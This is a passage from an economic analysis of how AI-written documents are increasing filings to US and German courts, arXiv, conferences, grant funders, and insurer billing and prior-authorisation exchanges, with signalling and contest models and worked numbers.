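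As the model predicts, self-representation rose most in types of case where many people were already close to doing without a lawyer. The self-represented share rose sharply in a group that includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in a group that includes patents and product liability. The number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled from its 2015–2022 average, to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell.

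Many of these plaintiffs were probably new to the courts, though some may have dropped their lawyers. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall by as much as the number of self-represented cases rose. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that there were 3% fewer cases with lawyers in 2025 than in 2019, and 62% more self-represented cases.

Shah and Levy measured the burden on courts by counting docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing. By mid-2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. That increase combines about 87% more cases with 38% more entries per case. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers, so lawyers are probably using AI to write more too. Cases took no longer to resolve, so judges and their staff must have worked more or, like the reviewers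 at the software company, spent less time on each document, though the data do not show which.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the increase could have other causes. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. But that would produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell. The share of self-represented cases also stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, through a severe recession. The paper's explanation for 2025 is more persuasive. Federal agencies cut back consumer protection and civil rights enforcement that year, which left more people to sue for themselves. This could explain part of the 2025 jump, but not the increase already under way in 2024.

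Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those filed in early 2026. Georgetown Law doubts that such software is reliable on legal documents, but a single false alarm in 800 complaints suggests it rarely flags human writing by mistake. It may miss a lot of AI-written text, since people can rewrite what AI gives them.

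Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method and found signs of AI in 13.9% of recent complaints that self-represented plaintiffs had not written on a standard form. By comparison, the increase over the old average made up about 44% of self-represented cases in 2025. Either much of the AI use leaves no trace, for instance when a chatbot tells someone she has a case, or other causes matter more than Shah and Levy suppose. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

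### Wasted effort or overdue claims

In the American data, the average result did not get worse as the new cases arrived, which suggests that they were not mostly worthless. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while the total rose from about 2,000 to more than 4,000. Roughly 25% of the additional cases ended in a settlement, compared with about 20% of cases before the increase. Judges dismissed around 60% of cases both before and after it.

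Defendants also pay settlements to get rid of a nuisance, so a settlement does not prove that a claim was good. Outright wins remained below 1%. Levy, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, calls it "sort of unclear" whether people are getting substantively more access to justice. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), another version of Cohen-Sasson's study, found that judges were more likely to dismiss complaints with signs of AI, and did so earlier. This fits the stable average if the complaints with detectable AI use are the careless ones, from people who pasted in whatever the chatbot wrote.

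The German figures give more support to the view that people are claiming what they are owed. According to Sell, between a quarter and a third of the objections concluded in 2025 against job centre decisions succeeded at least in part, and 51% of those successes were due to officials' own mistakes or omissions. People filed about half a million objections that year. If these rates apply to all of them, official errors led to roughly 64,000 to 85,000 corrections. An office that makes this many mistakes should expect complaints, and presumably many people didn't complain in the past because it was hard to do.

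These rates cover objections in general, not AI-written ones specifically, and nobody has published success rates for AI-written urgent applications. At Duisburg, only 17% of full cases about basic income support succeeded even in part. Success rates also don't show whether the documents are longer than necessary. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) describes filings of up to 300 pages in Saxony's social courts. A woman whose job centre miscalculated her rent may have a valid claim that needs only one page, and another 299 would waste the court's time.

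### Fees, identity checks and other responses

Governments responded to AI-related demand in 56% of the 84 cases, though often only with guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues counted the main practical measures:

| Response | Cases | Example | Risk for honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for officials | 21 | Brazil uses software to detect fake medical certificates | The software may flag a genuine certificate |
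| More friction, such as fees, caps and blocks | 14 | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation | People who share a blocked address lose their say |
| Small changes to the service | 13 | South Korea lets courts check that cited case numbers are real | Slight |

They do not give a figure for offices that hired more staff. Hiring is the obvious response when the new claims are valid, but it is slow and expensive. In American federal courts, only Congress can create more judgeships, and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI.

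Friction is the quickest response to introduce, and Germany is considering it. taz reports that the states' justice ministers called in November 2026 for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", which Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, describes as a contribution that applicants themselves would pay.

Suppose the fee is €50 and a claimant has a 30% chance of winning €150. She expects to gain €45, so the fee deters her even though her case is reasonable. If the court refunds the fee to people who win, she expects to pay only €35 and goes ahead. Someone with a 5% chance expects to gain €7.50 and stays away under either rule. A refundable fee therefore separates strong claims from weak ones better than a flat fee does. But the claimant still needs €50 on the day she files, and someone whose benefits have just stopped may not have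 it. A waiver for poor applicants would solve this, but they would have to fill in another form and the court would have to check it. In a court that deals largely with people on low incomes, a waiver might cover most of the applicants the fee was meant to discourage.

A fee may also help less than its supporters hope. American federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, yet the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. A fee also doesn't make filings shorter, and it could encourage people to put more into each one. Excessive length or complexity was already a problem in nine tenths of the cases in the dataset.

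Identity checks are better suited to offices that receive hundreds of requests from one sender, because they let the office limit requests per person. They can also save honest applicants time if the office then fills in the details it already holds. However, they keep out people without the right documents or a suitable phone, who are often the same people the old paper form kept out.

The NRV has a more promising proposal for dealing with long filings, a simple digital service for applying to the social courts. An applicant could enter the date of the decision, the amount in dispute and the reason she thinks the decision is wrong, and attach the letter from the job centre. She would not need AI to write 20 pages, and the judge would not have to search them for the point. Such services can take years to build, and they would not prevent weak claims. Job centres could also prevent many well-founded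 claims by making fewer mistakes.

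## Scientific papers, grant proposals and job applications

Employers, research funders and scientific conferences turn most applicants away, whereas courts have to deal with every valid case. Selectors have long chosen partly by how much effort an application showed. AI can produce the same text with hardly any effort, so they learn less from reading it.

### Spence's model

In 1973 the American economist Michael Spence explained how effort can reveal quality. An employer cannot see how able a candidate is, but she can see whether the candidate has done something difficult, such as finishing a degree. This works as a costly signal only if it is harder for weak candidates than for strong ones. (An ordeal, by contrast, sorts people by how much they value the benefit.)

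Suppose an interview is worth B to any candidate, and a tailored cover letter costs a strong candidate s and a weak one w. The letter separates the two if

s < B < w

Suppose that sending a tailored letter brings an applicant a benefit, B, of €100. A strong programmer sees at once what the job involves and writes the letter in an hour, which she values at €40. A weak one needs three hours, or €120. The strong programmer gains €60 by writing and the weak one would lose €20, so only the strong one writes. An employer who interviews everyone who sent a tailored letter therefore sees all the strong programmers and none of the weak ones.

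Now suppose AI cuts both costs to a tenth, to €4 and €12. The letter still costs the weak programmer three times as much, but he gains €88 by sending one, so both write. The employer has more letters to read and learns nothing from them. The strong programmer has to keep writing, because a candidate without a letter would look worse.

The employer could ask for n times as much tailored material. This would deter only the weak candidate if 4n < 100 < 12n, so n must be between about 8.3 and 25. At nine times the material, the strong candidate spends €36, almost what she spent before AI, and the employer has nine times as much to read. But if AI makes the letter equally easy for both candidates, the employer needs a different test, because any amount of writing that deters the weak candidate also deters the strong one.

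It isn't always bad when a polished cover letter stops being a useful signal of an applicant's ability. The polish partly reflected fluency in English, which takes more effort for a good programmer from Cairo than for a mediocre one from Chicago.

### Cover letters on a freelance site

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this failure on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out roughly halfway through that period.

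To measure the signal, they had a language model score how well each proposal fitted its job. The model answered nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description, with a 0, 1 or 2. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got zero on the questions about tailoring. To measure effort, they timed how long workers took to apply after opening the job page. Before ChatGPT, the average was a minute and a half.

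Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who spent more time on a proposal scored higher, and the time they spent predicted whether they would complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay far less for a high score, and a high score no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher.

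| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Chance that an application wins (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Job completion rate (before = 1) | 1 | 0.99 |

An employer who read every proposal had to read about 6,900 words per job, up from about 2,600. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since more newcomers were also applying.

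The study's best-known results, on who gets hired, come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate how much employers valued ability and how hard workers of different ability found it to write proposals. They then simulated the market without proposals. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they are hired less often when employers have little besides price to go on.

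The simulation is closer to a worst case than a forecast. It assumes that employers find no substitute for the proposal, although they could also message candidates or set a test. It also infers workers' ability from their bids and effort; nobody tested their coding. Even in this simulation, the total value of the market fell by only 1%. Employers came out slightly ahead because they paid lower wages, which an employer with a fixed salary scale could not do.

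Substitutes also take applicants' time. If an employer asked all 63 applicants for an hour of trial work, together they would spend 63 hours competing for a job that typically pays about $108.

### The arXiv cap

Scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each one is original research of interest to the field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year for the first eight years and 40% a year for the next two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

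Gault (2026) describes how arXiv tightened its rules over about a year:

- In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, unless they had already passed peer review.
- In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established author to endorse them. An academic email address used to be enough.
- In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI text without checking it. The blog Economist Writing Every Day lists what counts as proof, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user.
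- On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three in process at once.

The critics predict this in their fourth step, in which organisations add rules to cope with the surplus. But the cap replaced an older practice of moderators limiting authors case by case.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day. The cap applies only to the author who submits a paper, so five colleagues can still post ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns.

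But the total is a poor test of the cap, which was meant to save moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, so good papers could wait days or weeks. If the cap stops one person from posting 20 careless papers while 30 others post one good paper each, submissions go up and the moderators are still better off. We can't tell from the October figure whether this happened.

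Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap in principle, arguing that it ties the pace of published science to the hours arXiv's volunteers can spare, when a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Her objection is strong if good scientists regularly have more than two papers a month to post, but not if the cap mostly affects people who split one study into several articles. Boboris concedes part of her point by calling the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

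### A video for every paper

In computer science, conferences select papers much as journals do. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. Its programme committee worried that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and adopted experimental rules for 2027. Under these rules, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

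The STOC committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 submissions was a reasonable estimate, with perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, while the machine learning conference ICLR tripled from 20,000 submissions to 60,000. STOC might have grown even more without its rules, but a limit of five papers per person could do little to reduce the total, since 333 people with five papers each would be enough to reach 1,665.

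An author who worked out a proof herself can probably make the video in an afternoon, while someone who only prompted a model has to study the proof first. The video therefore takes more work for the people the committee wants to discourage, as Spence's condition requires. But STOC allows authors to use AI for the slides and for organising the talk. A person could read out 25 minutes of AI-written explanation without anyone interrupting to ask a question.

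At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos last 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch them but may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors do most of the work. If each talk took a day to prepare and record, they spent 1,665 working days in total, more than seven years' work for one person.

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether its author can explain it, so reviewers learn little about correctness from the video. But the committee also wants speakers who can discuss their results, and a recorded talk is direct evidence of that. Asking for videos only after a first reading would reduce the work. If 400 papers remained by then, the other 1,265 authors or teams wouldn't need to record one. The committee would lose any deterrent effect the video has on careless submissions, but with 1,665 papers on the list, that effect doesn't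 look large.

### How funders have responded

Funders have limited money, so they have less room than a repository to accept more submissions. The European Research Council (ERC) gives early-career scientists Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million. UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026) records 4,807 proposals for 421 grants. For the next round, Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) gives 7,710 proposals for 373 grants. The number of proposals per grant rose from 11 to 21, so reviewers have nearly twice as many to read for each one funded. AI would have had to cut the time needed to write a proposal by 45% to keep the total writing time per grant the same.

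ERC president Maria Leptin said that language models help applicants write much faster, but AI is not the only cause of the rise in applications and may not be the main one. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the ERC also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to anyone within ten years of it. This doubled the window, so if the newly eligible had applied at the same rate as everyone else, applications would have doubled without any AI. ERC figures for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, also suggest that AI is not the only cause. Senior scientists can use the same chatbots, yet applications rose by only 3.9% in 2026, after a jump of nearly a third the year before.

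The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced limits a year before arXiv did. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) limits a lead researcher to six applications per calendar year and rules out any that AI has substantially developed. The NIH notice exempts training and conference grants. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it can withhold future funding or end the grant.

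Universities have turned the ban into a compliance task. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the university's lead researcher on a proposal to certify that AI did not substantially develop it. Signing takes a few seconds whether or not the statement is true, so the certification alone doesn't distinguish honest applicants from dishonest ones. The threat of losing a grant deters lying only if NIH has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

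UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced eight measures that began in October 2026. It wants to halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031. The measures include limiting applications in popular competitions, interviewing applicants for riskier awards, and having UKRI staff reject some proposals before experts see them. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* reports that twenty research organisations are using or considering similar controls.

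Limits on proposals often apply to a university instead of a person. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, cites a review of peer review that identified two hazards: some of the work moves to the university, which has to hold its own contest to decide which proposals go forward, and the university may be worse at choosing than the funder. Total effort can still fall if the internal contest is simple. For example, nine people avoid writing a full proposal if the university picks one of ten ideas from one-page summaries, but only the funder saves time if all ten have to write full proposals.

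UKRI also plans to use more distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. The number of reviews then grows with the number of applications, which prevents the backlog that builds up when the number of reviewers is fixed. Applying also takes longer. If each applicant reviews six proposals and spends two hours on each, that adds 12 hours of work, even for someone whose proposal AI drafted in ten minutes. However, applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and those who let AI write their proposals may let it write their reviews too.

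Software can sort the applications instead. In a British call for cybersecurity research funded by UKRI, AI eliminated half of the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess all the rejected applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), so any time the software had saved was lost. UKRI's own, more cautious trial compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made.

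### AI-written peer reviews

Reviewers are under the same pressure as moderators. If each of ICLR's 60,000 submissions needs four reviews and each review takes four hours, the conference needs 960,000 hours of expert time, or more than 500 working years. Some reviewers have used AI for part of the work. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially changed or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, flagged about a fifth of ICLR's reviews as entirely machine-written. Both figures depend on statistical detection and don't measure the quality of the reviews.

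Funders and conferences disagree about which uses of AI to allow. NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced clearer boundaries for reviewers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and dropped the conference's ban on AI-generated text in papers. STOC lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and look for earlier work. It made submissions public partly so that reviewers could give papers to a chatbot without breaking confidentiality.

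An editor gains little from a machine-written review, because she could have generated one herself. Agreement among several such reviews may even mislead her, because reviewers who used similar models probably share the same blind spots, as the nine AI judges in Kohli's experiment did. AI seems more useful before submission, when authors can correct errors before reviewers spend time on them. For its 2026 edition, STOC offered automated feedback on drafts to authors who opted in.

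### Which requirements restore information

Spence's condition can be used to judge the new requirements. Each should be harder to meet for weak applicants than for strong ones, and the difference should come from the quality of the work.

| Requirement | Is it harder for weak applicants? | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Only in that prolific authors must choose their best | Universities, if they have to choose |
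| Signed statement about AI | No, unless someone can detect lies | Every applicant, briefly |
| Endorsement by an established author | Partly, but also hard for good newcomers without contacts | New authors and endorsers |
| Recorded video | Yes, until reading out an AI script works as well | Every author |
| Live interview | Yes, because questions are unpredictable | Candidates and the panel |
| Early results | Partly, but also hard in neglected fields | Applicants |

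When every proposal is well written, a panel will naturally give more weight to data and partnerships that an applicant already has. This demand for early results is easy to overlook because it isn't a formal rule. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers. One wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, for which nobody has built a dataset. The other studies a popular English-language system and has preliminary results. The panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if it always favors such projects, the lack of earlier research will keep the small language unstudied. Early results are harder for the first researcher to get for reasons unrelated to her ability, so they are a bad signal even though AI cannot easily fake them.

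The live interview is the best of these tests, but it takes the most staff time. Interviewing 100 applicants for an hour each takes a three-member panel 300 person-hours, compared with 30 if the panel first reduces the field to ten. UKRI's decision to reserve interviews for higher-risk awards follows this logic.

A funder can also stop trying to rank the leading applications when they are too close. Research POP describes a proposal to have reviewers pick a group of strong applications and then draw the winners at random. This would save the hours that panels spend on distinctions they can't reliably make, though the draw adds no information. It might also attract more applicants, since anyone who expects to reach the final group has a fair chance of winning.

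### More papers and more science

Submissions to arXiv have doubled, which could mean twice as much science or the same amount divided among twice as many papers. arXiv reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors who split one study into several papers. The STOC committee is worried about papers that make real progress on important problems but are written by people who can't explain them. Such papers may be valuable to science even if they are a nuisance to a conference.

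Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 monthly papers used to be worth reading, and that 3,000 of the present 40,000 are. Scientists then have 50% more good papers than before, but they have to look through a third more abstracts to find each one, because the share worth reading has fallen from one in ten to about one in 13. People who say AI is speeding up science and people who say it is producing too many bad papers could both be right.

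These shares are invented, and we can't work out the real ones by counting submissions. It would help to know how many of the new papers other scientists build on, or how many of the papers' results can be replicated. Either would take years to measure, and most of the growth is less than two years old.

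## Billing and prior authorisation between hospitals and insurers

American hospitals and doctors send health insurers bills and requests for approval, and insurers often reply with questions, refusals or lower payments. Both sides now use AI to write these documents and to process the ones they receive. Either side can gain by sending another document, even when both would be better off with fewer.

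### How billing codes and approvals work

After an office visit, the doctor's practice sends the insurer a code that determines the payment. For a patient the practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215, and the higher ones are for longer visits or more complex decisions. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as examples of the difference in payment between codes. BCBS's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains that for a hospital stay, the insurer instead pays a set amount for the type of admission, and more if the hospital records other conditions that complicate it.

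Coding intensity is the average complexity of these codes, which determines how much they pay. It depends on the notes as well as the patient. If a doctor sees a diabetic woman about a cough and also adjusts her insulin, the visit may qualify for a higher code that could pay $40 more. But the practice can only defend that code if the note mentions the insulin.

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval that a doctor must obtain before giving certain treatments. The doctor's staff check whether the patient's plan requires it, fill in a form and attach the medical notes. The insurer then approves the treatment, refuses it or asks for more information. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), four large insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedures between them, but only 3% of these require it under all four. Insurers initially deny about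 one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans, patients and doctors appeal 12% of denials and win 82% of those appeals. They presumably appeal the strongest cases, so the denials they don't appeal may be justified more often.

The institute, citing *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024), estimates that each round of a request costs the doctor's side $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. A request that goes back and forth twice would cost the two sides $120 to $160 together. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, cited in *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, doctors and their staff reported spending 12 hours a week on about 43 requests per doctor, or 17 minutes each. The association campaigns against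 prior authorisation (Tradeoffs, 2023), so its members' estimates may be high.

A doctor who writes a more detailed justification is more likely to get approval, but the insurer pays to read it. If the insurer asks a further question, answering it costs the doctor another $20 to $30, and if she gives up, the insurer saves the price of the treatment. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (Rediger, 2026) concludes that both sides have rational reasons to keep adding administrative staff and software.

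### A contest over a fixed sum

Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute a payment of V. The hospital writes x pages in support of its claim, the insurer writes y pages against it, and each page costs its writer c. If the hospital's chance of winning equals its share of the pages, its expected gain is

Vx / (x + y) − cx

The hospital keeps writing until another page would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

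Vy / (x + y)² = c

The insurer faces the same equation with x and y swapped, so both write the same number of pages:

x = y = V / (4c)

Each side spends a quarter of the amount in dispute (cx = V/4), so together they spend half of it. If the dispute is over $400 and a page costs $10, each side writes 10 pages and spends $100. If AI halves the cost of a page to $5, each side writes 20 pages, still spends $100 and still wins half of the time. This doubling of pages is a rebound with an elasticity of exactly 1.

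In the model, a side that ignores the technology also loses more often if the other side uses it to produce pages more cheaply. If a page costs the hospital c₁ and the insurer c₂, the hospital writes Vc₂ / (c₁ + c₂)² pages and wins with probability c₂ / (c₁ + c₂).

| Who uses AI | Hospital's pages | Insurer's pages | Hospital's chance of winning | Hospital's gain after costs | Insurer's gain after costs |
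|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 50% | $100 | $100 |
| Hospital only | 18 | 9 | 67% | $178 | $44 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 50% | $100 | $100 |

The hospital gains $78 per dispute by buying the software first, and the insurer then gains $56 by buying it too. Once both have it, they are in the same position as before, but with the added cost of the software.

### When the paperwork is worth writing

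The outcome of a real dispute matters a great deal to the patient, which the contest model leaves out, so paperwork that helps the insurer decide correctly is not wasted. Suppose a wrong decision about surgery harms a patient by the equivalent of $2,000. If the first 20 pages, which cost $200 to write by hand, reduce the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 5%, they are worth $300. With AI, the same pages would cost $100, so the two sides would save $100 if they stopped there. If they write 40 pages instead, they spend $200 again, and the extra pages are worthwhile only if they improve the decision further.

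The model also assumes that both sides can write as much as they like. If the insurer accepts only a standard form, AI that halves the effort of filling it in halves the cost. Most requests involve little dispute, because insurers approve nine in ten at the first attempt and both sides want those finished quickly.

Extra pages may also matter less than they do in the model. If the chance of winning depends on xʳ and yʳ instead of x and y, each side spends rV/4. When the medical facts largely settle the dispute, r is small. If r is 0.2, each side spends only $20 on a $400 dispute. Cheaper pages still don't reduce that spending, but much less money is wasted.

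### The Peterson workshop

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, invited senior people from hospitals, insurers, software companies, investment firms and federal agencies to a closed workshop. It published the conclusions in April. Several participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the correspondence about a single request. One person from the medical side complained that "Bots don't get tired of asking questions" and that the review queue was growing as a result.

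This is what the contest model predicts, but the workshop did not measure how common it is. The participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against their companies' records. The report's headline conclusion is that AI has not reduced costs across the system, but the evidence it gives is that nobody has yet shown a lower average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. The institute says it is too soon to tell whether the investment will pay off.

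The workshop's other main conclusion was that AI scribes and coding tools are raising bills. Caroline Pearson, the institute's executive director, told Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Anonymity may have made the participants more honest, since hospitals have no obvious reason to admit this in front of the companies that pay them. The three groups may still have disagreed about whether the higher codes were justified.

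### What prior authorisation saves

The best evidence on whether approval requirements are worth their paperwork comes from Medicare's drug insurance. Medicare assigns low-income members to default plans at random (*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*). Only some of these plans require approval for a particular drug, so researchers can compare members across plans much as they would in an experiment.

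Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, found that requiring approval reduced the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken it got a related drug instead, and the other half got neither. Abolishing the requirements would raise drug spending by $96 per member per year, or 3.6%, and save about $10 in paperwork.

The requirements therefore saved almost ten dollars for every dollar of paperwork, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are pure red tape. The net saving after paperwork is $86, so the requirements are worthwhile for society if patients valued what they lost at less than that. But some of the $96 was profit transferred from drug companies rather than a gain to society, since a patented pill often costs far less to make than to buy.

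The study covers drugs, and a delay to cancer surgery could do more harm than a switch to a cheaper pill. In *Are the Tradeoffs from Prior Authorization Worth It?*, Altman (2026) describes a survey in which four in ten people with chronic conditions called prior authorisation their biggest single burden in getting care. Economic Liberties, a group that wants to ban the practice, reports that one in five privately insured adults had a denial in the family in the past year, and that 28% of those adults said the denial made the health problem worse. These surveys reveal harms that a study of drug spending would miss, though patients can't always know how they would have fared with the treatment.

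Some of the saving probably comes from doctors who prescribe another drug because they don't want to fill in the form. Prior authorisation then works partly by being tedious, and AI that fills in the form weakens that deterrent. AI could save at most the $10 of paperwork, so if it also brought back more than about a tenth of the $96 in spending, insurers and doctors together would pay more than before. Participants in the Peterson workshop raised the same concern, that justifications written with AI could lead to more approvals and higher spending. But if the additional approvals went to patients who needed the drug, the earlier saving had come from those patients not getting it.

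### Approval during the visit

Some insurers and software companies are trying to settle requests while the patient is still in the room. If a doctor orders 18 sessions of physical therapy but the guideline supports 12, the software could approve 12 immediately and list what the doctor must show to justify the other six. This limits the number of exchanges between hospital and insurer, which is more promising than making each exchange cheaper.

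Early results look good, but they come from the companies that sell the systems. Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, reported that a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic reduced appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. Denials for missing information are the easiest to fix because nobody disagrees about the treatment. The pilot provides little evidence about requests where the doctor and the insurer disagree on what the patient needs.

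Federal rules will make it easier for computers to exchange prior authorisation requests. By January 2027, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer must let doctors' software look up the requirements and receive decisions. The rules also require insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. They are far from that target, since most requests still involve manual work such as phone calls and faxes. The rules leave each insurer free to decide what counts as medically necessary, so one insurer can routinely approve a request that another disputes.

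Meanwhile, traditional Medicare has mostly done without prior authorisation, but it is now testing an AI-assisted version for a few services that doctors often provide unnecessarily. This creates new paperwork, but it may be worthwhile for the same reason as the drug requirements, if it prevents enough useless treatment.

### How much time AI scribes save

The clinical note that an AI scribe drafts is also the evidence for the bill. The largest comparison of clinicians with and without scribes is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It covers 8,581 doctors, nurse practitioners and other clinicians at five American academic medical centres, and compares how working time changed for the 1,809 who got a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025 and for those who did not.

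| Change after getting a scribe | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time writing notes, per 8 hours of scheduled appointments | −16 minutes (10%) |
| All time in the electronic record, per 8 hours of scheduled appointments | −13 minutes (3%) |
| Time in the record outside working hours | No significant change |
| Visits per week | +0.49 (1.7%) |

Clinicians spent a little of the saved time on other tasks in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that these were checking notes and answering messages, but they did not measure where the time went. The saving also varied widely. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes on notes, while surgical specialists saved 7. Clinicians who used their scribe in at least half of their visits also saved 27 minutes, but they made up only about a third of those who had one. Most clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those with and without one may have differed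 in ways the comparison could not adjust for. However, a randomised trial of two scribes at a single site had similar results. One product reduced documentation time by 9.5%, and the other made no clear difference.

The Peterson report gives a much smaller saving of about two hours per physician per year. At the JAMA rate, a clinician with three eight-hour days of appointments a week, for 46 weeks, would save about 37 hours on notes. The two-hour figure comes from a study of the Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors saved 15,791 hours, according to the AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (2025). That is 2.2 hours for each of the 7,260 physicians who used the scribe. But many of them hardly used it. Kaiser Permanente reports that fewer than half used it in 100 or more visits between October 2023 and December 2024, and the average was about 340 visits.

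The two-hour figure therefore understates what a regular user saves. The total works out at 23 seconds per visit, so a doctor who used the scribe for all 1,300 of her yearly visits would save about 8 hours. Low use explains the difference between 2 and 8 hours, but the difference between 8 and 37 must come from the doctors, the software or how time was measured. Permanente reports that frequent users saved two and a half times as much per note as the others, so 8 hours may be too low for someone who uses the scribe all day. For a regular user, the JAMA estimate is the better guide, since it compares clinicians who had a scribe with colleagues who did not.

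AI scribes save doctors a modest sixteen minutes a day, but doctors may value them for other reasons. In a study of 263 providers cited by Trilliant Health, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the JAMA study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain such changes. Correcting a note may be less tiring than remembering a conversation and typing it up in the evening.

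### More visits and higher codes

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examines how scribes affected billing at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one of the five centres in the JAMA study. The data cover 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. American insurers price medical work in relative value units, and a more complex visit counts for more units. Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates.

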